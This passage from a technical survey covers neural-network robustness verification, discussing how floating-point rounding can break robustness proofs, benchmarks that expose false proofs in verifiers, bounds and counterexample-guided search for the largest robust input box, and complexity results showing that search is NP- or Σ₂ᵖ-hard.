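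Rounding error can make a correct proof useless. Suppose a network computes its margin as (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³) − 0.5. In exact arithmetic the margin is 0.5 for every input, so the network is robust everywhere. The deployed version, running in double precision, rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, so its margin is −0.5 and it is always wrong. Real networks don't have such extreme weights, but a smaller error can change the answer wherever the margin is close to zero.

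The order of operations may also differ between machines, or even between runs. *TAO* (2025) attributes such differences to how software combines operations and schedules them on hardware, and notes that proofs over real numbers can certify networks that fail when executed. The verifier also rounds, so its lower bound may be slightly too high.

One remedy is to require a larger margin. If rounding can change each score by at most η, a proof that the exact margin exceeds 2η everywhere in the region also covers the deployed network. The small positive constant that Liu and colleagues require would provide this margin if it were at least 2η. Finding a valid η for the particular software and hardware is the difficult part. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates for rounded computation.

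Maximal regions are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because the search pushes their faces toward inputs where the margin is zero. L is again the most the margin can change per unit of distance. If moving a face by the tolerance τ brings in a counterexample, some input already in the box lies within τ of it, so the lowest margin in the box is at most L·τ. The margin can therefore stay above 2η throughout the box only if τ is greater than 2η/L. With L = 1 and η = 0.0001, a box with a face blocked at a tolerance of 0.0002 or less cannot meet this requirement. A method can still use a finer tolerance if it treats every input with a margin of 2η or less as a failure, which makes the region slightly smaller.

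Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years, the verification competition accepted inputs that slightly violated the stated limits. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changes the problem, and a proof of robustness and a counterexample could both have counted as correct for the same region. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overrule another tool's proof. A claim that a face is blocked also needs an input exactly within the tested box, because an input just outside it doesn't show that the box contains a counterexample.

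### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

The competition's organisers can't catch every false proof, because they usually don't know the right answer. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect result and gains 10 for a correct one, but the organisers can detect a false claim of robustness only if another tool finds a counterexample. Test problems with known answers remove the need for that counterexample.

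*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers for false proofs. It contains 26 networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly, so attack programs have trouble finding the failures. Any verifier that reports robustness on one of these problems has made an error. The tests exposed bugs in the leading verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of this kind, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any claim of robustness on it probably indicates a bug.

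Troxell and colleagues instead built 225 problems in which the network is robust. The best of five verifiers, α,β-CROWN, proved robustness in 193 of them. These problems can reveal timeouts and false counterexamples, but not false proofs, since a program that always answered "robust" would get a perfect score. A separate set of non-robust problems revealed the false proofs mentioned earlier.

That bug was in the code that combines the results of checking several possible failures, such as a digit classifier choosing any of nine wrong classes. The faulty routine appeared to return only the result of the last check. If an earlier class could outscore the correct one but the last could not, the verifier reported the network robust. Troxell and colleagues proposed a fix that stops as soon as it finds a class that can outscore the correct one, and reports robustness only after ruling out every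 wrong class.

Some of the known answers are less certain than others. Troxell and colleagues say that every problem comes with an analytic proof, but for the 22 polynomial networks they ran a local optimiser from 50 random starting points and labelled a network robust if it found no failure. This search can miss failures, so a verifier result that contradicts a "robust" label could be correct.

As with balls, a false "not robust" only makes a box too small, while a false "robust" can put adversarial examples inside it. Running the network on the supposed counterexample for each face exposes a false "not robust". For a 784-pixel image, this takes at most 1,568 runs, which is very little computation. A false "robust" is harder to check, but a second verifier can test the final box with a single query, however long the search took. If it also returns "robust", the result is less likely to be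 due to a bug in one program, but both verifiers may still ignore rounding in the deployed network.

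## What would a proof of optimality require?

A claim that a box is size-optimal has two parts with different logical forms. With f for the margin, they are:

- Robustness: every input x in the box has f(x) > 0.
- Optimality: the box is robust, and every larger box around the given input contains some x with f(x) ≤ 0.

A single input can show that a box is not robust. Showing that a box is not optimal requires finding a larger box and proving that it is robust. Proving optimality is harder still, because it requires showing that each of the infinitely many larger boxes contains a counterexample.

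One counterexample can rule out many boxes, and the difficulty of a proof depends on how many counterexamples it takes to rule them all out. For balls with a fixed centre, the nearest counterexample is enough. For inclusion-maximal boxes, 2d counterexamples are enough, one per face, but no comparable limit holds for size-optimal boxes.

### A complete answer about one box

An exact verifier can determine everything about the margin in one box without providing any information about the others. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that bounds the lowest margin in a region from both sides. The upper bound comes from a nonlinear solver that uses the same exact complementarity encoding as LEVIS, so each solution is a real input with a known margin. The lower bound comes from β-CROWN inside a branch-and-bound search. The search ends when the bounds are within ε of each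 other, or earlier if their signs show whether the region is robust.

The upper bounds are tight. On ten digit images with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they were on average 0.43 above the true minimum, while α-CROWN's lower bounds were 35.53 below it. Computing an upper bound took 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 161 seconds for a full integer program. But if the search stops with the lower bound below zero and the upper bound above it, the region remains undecided, so Li, Kazi and colleagues class E-Globe as formally incomplete.

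The printed algorithm also has an error. After a split, it takes the highest lower bound among the pieces as the bound for the whole region. The minimum could lie in any piece, so it should take the lowest. If two halves have bounds of 0.1 and −0.5, the printed rule gives 0.1 and certifies a region that may contain a counterexample.

Even with this corrected, the "global" optimum that E-Globe approximates is the lowest margin over all inputs in a fixed region. For the box [0, 0.19] × [0, 1] in the two-input network, both bounds would approach 0.01 whether or not a larger robust box existed elsewhere. Closing the search gap requires a pair of bounds on the size of the box instead of the margin.

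### Counterexamples limit the size of every robust box

Any robust box gives a lower bound on the optimal size. Counterexamples give an upper bound, because a robust box must exclude all of them. The largest box that excludes the known counterexamples, robust or not, is therefore at least as large as the largest robust box.

If (0.21, 0.51) is the only known counterexample in the two-input network, a box around (0, 0) can exclude it by keeping a below 0.21, for a summed width of less than 1.21, or by keeping b below 0.51, for a summed width of less than 1.51. No robust box can therefore reach a summed width of 1.51. The box [0, 1] × [0, 0.49] has a width of 1.49, so it is within 0.02 of the optimum. The other box, [0, 0.19] × [0, 1], has a width of 1.19, so the same bound shows only that it is within 0.32 of the optimum. It actually falls short by 0.31.

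Moving a counterexample toward the given input can tighten the bound. For example, a program can move the counterexample from (0.21, 0.51) to (0.2, 0.5), where the network still fails. Every box that contains the input and the old counterexample also contains the new one, so the new one rules out at least as many boxes. With the new counterexample, every robust box must have a summed width below 1.5, which is the exact limit. This step only requires running the network on a few inputs.

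The upper bound doesn't depend on a verifier's proof either, since running the network confirms each counterexample. It does require correctly calculating how large a box can be without containing any counterexample. If a solver runs out of time on this calculation, only the upper limit it has proved is safe to use.

A search like MaRVeL's collects counterexamples anyway, but a few of them may give a very weak bound. In the 90-step run, both features ranged from −1 to 1, and the counterexamples were at (0.88, 0.649) and (0.055, 0.649). They don't rule out the box [0.055, 0.88] × [−1, 1], which has both on its edge and a summed width of 2.825. The real optimum was about 1.25, less than half the bound these two counterexamples prove.

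Proving optimality for images takes many more counterexamples. Suppose each of d features ranges over an interval of width 1. A box can exclude any one counterexample by fixing a single feature at its given value, which reduces the box's summed width by at most 1. So n counterexamples always leave room for a box with a summed width of at least d − n. MaRVeL's boxes on the smaller digit network had an average width of 0.196 per pixel, or about 154 in total. Proving such a box optimal would take more than 630 counterexamples, and proving it at least half as wide as the optimum would take at least 477. Attack programs can find that many quickly, but a proof may need more than these minimums.

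### A loop that ends with a proof

The two bounds suggest an exact method. It alternates between finding the largest box that the known counterexamples allow and checking that box with a complete verifier:

1. For each known counterexample, choose a feature in which it differs from the given input, and don't let the box extend past the counterexample in that feature. Make the choices that allow the largest box, and call its size U.
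2. Pull back each face that touches a counterexample by a tolerance τ, or to the given input if that is nearer.
3. Verify the resulting box. If it is robust, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the verifier's counterexample toward the given input for as long as the network still fails, add it to the list, and return to step 1.

Every robust box meets the conditions in step 1, so U is always an upper bound on the optimum. If the box in step 3 is robust, its summed width is within 2dτ of U. For a 784-pixel image and a tolerance of 0.001, the gap averages at most 0.002 per pixel.

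In the two-input network with τ = 0.01, the loop first tries the whole square and fails. Suppose the verifier returns (1, 1). Step 4 lowers a to 0.2 and then b to 0.5. The largest box that (0.2, 0.5) allows is [0, 1] × [0, 0.5], and pulling the face of b back by τ gives [0, 1] × [0, 0.49]. The verifier proves this box robust, so two queries show that it is within 0.01 of the optimum. If the loop stored (1, 1) without moving it, each round would move only one face, and only by 0.01.

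The tolerance is necessary for the loop to end, because without it new counterexamples could lie closer and closer to old ones. The tolerance ensures that every new counterexample either differs from each old one by at least τ in some feature or lies on a different side of the given input. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, this allows at most (1/τ + 3)ᵈ counterexamples. For the image, that is about 10²³⁵³, so the bound proves that the loop ends but is useless for predicting when.

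If the loop stops early, U is still a valid upper bound, and it can only fall as the list grows. But the loop's candidates are too large until the end, so an interrupted run may not have produced any robust box. MaRVeL or a simple pass over the faces could provide one, and comparing its width with U would show how far from optimal it could be. U also remains valid if the verifier times out, but the loop needs a new counterexample to move to a different box.

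### How many counterexamples a proof needs

The number of maximal boxes is a poor guide to the length of a proof. The earlier network with 392 pairs of features has 2³⁹² maximal boxes, but 392 counterexamples are enough for a proof. Each sets one pair to (0.2, 0.5) and leaves the other features at zero. Together they limit the summed width of each pair to 1.5 and that of the whole box to 588. Robust boxes can come arbitrarily close to 588, so no smaller bound holds.

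A different network with the same number of features needs vastly more. Let all 784 features range from 0 to 1, let the given input be all zeros, and let the margin be

f(x) = 392 − Σ min(100·x_j, 1).

A ReLU network can compute this. A feature uses up its full share of the margin as soon as it reaches 0.01, so a robust box can give 391 features their full range. A proof that no robust box has a summed width of 392 must rule out every box that gives exactly 392 features their full range and fixes the rest at zero. The network fails in such a box only when all 392 of those features reach 0.01, so a counterexample for one choice of features lies outside the box for any other choice. The list therefore needs a separate counterexample for each of about 10²³⁴ choices.

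The formula shows that the margin never rises as a feature increases, so the margin in any box is lowest at the upper corner. A person can therefore get the answer by checking that corner, without listing cases. Counterexamples stored as fixed inputs can't express this argument.

### Storing a position instead of an input

Finding the largest robust box is a semi-infinite programming problem, which means it has finitely many variables and infinitely many conditions. The variables are the positions of the box's 2d faces, and there is one condition for every input in the box. The standard method, from Blankenship and Falk (1976), solves the problem with a short list of conditions, finds the condition that the solution violates most, adds it to the list, and repeats.

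The inputs in a box change when its faces move, so the conditions use each input's relative position v, which always ranges over the same unit cube. The formula x = l + (u − l)v, used earlier for the gradient of the lowest margin, converts v to an input. The search stores v for each counterexample and requires the margin at that position to be at least a small constant κ in every later candidate.

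In the two-input network, suppose the whole square fails at its upper corner, so that v = (1, 1). With κ = 0.01, the next box must have a margin of at least 0.01 at its own upper corner, so its upper bound must be at most 0.19 for a or at most 0.49 for b. The largest such box is [0, 1] × [0, 0.49], which is robust. In the network with 784 features, the same single position replaces the 10²³⁴ counterexamples.

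If both steps find true optima and the verifier accepts any positive margin, the search ends after finitely many rounds. Otherwise, the endless series of candidates would eventually include two that were almost identical, one with a margin of at least κ and the other with a margin of at most zero, at almost the same stored position. This is impossible because the margin is continuous. The final box is robust and at least as large as every box whose lowest margin is at least κ.

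This approach requires a much larger integer program to choose the next box. Each stored position adds another copy of the whole network, so 100 positions in a network with 100 ReLUs could need 10,000 yes/no variables. The box's location also isn't fixed in advance, so the solver has to bound each ReLU's input over the whole domain. In tests by Tjeng and colleagues, bounds that wide greatly slowed solving even with a single copy of the network.

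*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) connects robust optimisation to a different use of counterexamples, which is to repair the network while the required regions stay the same. Nobody appears to have published a semi-infinite search for the largest robust box of a neural network.

### Choosing the box is hard even when checking it is easy

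Once the counterexamples are fixed, step 1 of the loop is a geometric problem. A box can exclude a counterexample using any feature where the counterexample differs from the given input. This gives up to d options for each counterexample, and up to dⁿ combinations for n counterexamples.

In *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*, Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues (2011) studied the problem of finding the largest box by volume that contains none of n given points in d dimensions. They proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in a time that grows like n to a power much smaller than d, unless a standard conjecture about logical satisfiability is false. This holds both for boxes placed anywhere in the unit cube and for boxes that must contain the origin, such as boxes around an all-black image.

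The requirement to contain a given input can make approximation much harder. *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (Dumitrescu and Jiang, 2009) shows how to approximate the largest volume in nearly linear time when d is small and the box can go anywhere. For boxes that must contain the origin, Giannopoulos and colleagues rule out even an approximation within a factor of 2ⁿ by any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n times some function of d. Such a large factor is possible because volume is the product of the widths, so a few very narrow intervals can make a box almost arbitrarily small.

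For summed width, a simpler argument shows that the problem is NP-hard. Suppose each counterexample raises two pixels of a black image to 0.01. To exclude it, a box must keep at least one of the two below 0.01. If we draw a dot for each pixel and a line between the two pixels of each counterexample, no line can join two pixels that have their full range. Finding the largest set of dots with no lines between them is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

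A ReLU network can have exactly these failures. Checking a given box is then trivial, since a program only has to look at each pair of pixels. Choosing the best box is still NP-hard, so even an instant, perfect verifier would not make the search gap easy to close.

### What complexity theory says about robust boxes

Verification and search are both hard for general ReLU networks, and combining them is probably harder than either alone. The closest results concern explanations that fix some features and let the rest vary. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of classifier whose features are all 0 or 1, including binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers.

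| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does fixing this set of features guarantee the class? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does fixing some set of at most k features guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

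The top row corresponds to finding the nearest failure, the middle row to verifying one region, and the bottom row to searching over regions and verifying each one. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could also get instant answers to NP questions. Most theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved the Σ₂ᵖ result for continuous features, including features that can vary only within a small distance of their given values. They also showed that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even to find a sufficient set whose size is within a factor of d^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest, for any positive ε. To avoid the search, they trained networks to output a small explanation with each prediction, but this doesn't prove that the explanation is the smallest.

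None of these theorems is about boxes whose faces can stop anywhere, but a small change to the network extends the result of Barceló and colleagues to them:

1. Relabel the features so that the given input is all zeros, and let each feature take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Put a steep layer in front of the network. It leaves 0 at 0, turns every value from δ upward into 1, and rises in a straight line between them.
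3. Add a bonus to the margin for values on the slope, large enough that they can't cause a failure unless some nearby combination of zeros and ones also fails.

An interval that reaches δ now allows the same failures as one that reaches 1. If δ is less than 1/d, the intervals that do not reach δ have a combined width below 1. A robust box with a summed width of at least d − k therefore exists exactly when fixing some set of at most k features guarantees the class, so deciding whether a robust box of a given summed width exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

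This explains why the exact methods alternate between two solvers. An integer program can only express questions in NP. If Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, no efficient translation can turn the search for the largest robust box into a single integer program. This is a worst-case result, though, and particular networks may be much easier, as with verification.

### Proofs of the smallest explanation

There are finitely many candidate explanations, so the exact loop needs no tolerance. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gave such a loop and applied it to ReLU networks encoded as integer programs. For each counterexample, the loop stores the set of features that changed. The next candidate fixes a minimum hitting set, which is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every stored set. The method is called implicit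 hitting sets because the loop discovers the stored sets as it runs.

This can work well on the earlier 784-pixel network, which fails when the first pixel and at least one other both reach 0.01. The loop starts with no pixels fixed. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample that changes only pixels 1 and 2. Fixing either pixel would exclude it, and the loop might choose pixel 2. If the next counterexample changes only pixels 1 and 3, fixing pixel 1 is the only way to exclude both counterexamples with a single pixel. The verifier then proves that fixing pixel 1 is enough, so the loop has found a smallest explanation in three queries. A single pass through the pixels in an unlucky order would instead fix the other 783.

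Unlike MaRVeL, which freezes faces, the loop chooses the whole set again in every round, so a bad early choice does no lasting harm.

Even a smallest explanation may not lead to the largest box. In the two-input network, fixing a and fixing b are both smallest explanations. Widening the fixed feature's interval as far as possible then gives the box with a summed width of 1.2 in one case and the box with a summed width of 1.5 in the other.

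The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. Wu and colleagues write that methods based on minimum hitting sets often require too much computation for large models and inputs with many features, so VeriX makes a single pass instead. They also note that La Malfa and colleagues (2021) computed optimal robust explanations for language models that classify the sentiment of a text. One version lets each word change only to one of its k closest neighbours, which keeps the set of possible inputs finite.

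### Proofs of the largest box for tree ensembles

Izza and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that the exact loop can work for boxes, using ensembles of decision trees. One solver proposes the largest box by volume that excludes all known counterexamples, and a second solver checks it. Trees have finitely many thresholds, so the loop needs no tolerance here either. Each counterexample also represents a whole cell between thresholds, so excluding it removes the entire cell.

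They compared these regions with ones that were only inclusion-maximal, on 12 small datasets with 25 inputs each. The table shows some of the results for random forests. Volumes are averages, given as percentages of the input space, and the largest ratio is for a single input.

| Dataset | Features | Maximal region | Largest region | Largest ratio | Candidates tried | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
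| Iris | 4 | 9.65% | 9.85% | 2.3 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Bupa | 6 | 0.39% | 4.20% | 3,128 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.30% | 18.44% | 4,677 | 62.7 | 97.2 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.51% | 3.49% | 364 | 140.7 | 196.1 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 2.59% | 8.94% | 525 | 7.3 | 2.2 |

Both kinds of region come from exact reasoning, so the differences between them are due entirely to the search. On the iris data, the maximal regions were nearly as good as the largest ones. On the Bupa data, the largest regions had on average more than ten times the volume of the maximal ones. A user with only a maximal region could not tell which case applied.

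The amount of computation also varies in a way that the number of features doesn't explain. The thyroid data have the most features but needed only about seven candidates, compared with 141 for the wine data. The solver mattered too. With an integer-programming solver, all 300 runs finished within the 15-minute limit, but a logic-based solver given essentially the same problem timed out on 20 of the 25 wine inputs.

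These problems are small, with at most 21 features. In later work on explaining tree ensembles, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva note that logic-based methods often fail to scale as the trees get deeper or their number grows.

Neural networks lack thresholds, but a tolerance of 0.01 would give each feature about a hundred possible positions for its faces. The number of features and the time each check takes are larger problems. Even at 100 seconds per check, 141 candidates would take about four hours, plus the time needed to choose them. A proof of near-optimality therefore looks realistic for small networks on tables with about a dozen features, provided they need a similar number of candidates. An image needs hundreds of counterexamples before the upper bound comes close to the boxes that current methods find, and choosing the best box that avoids them is NP-hard.
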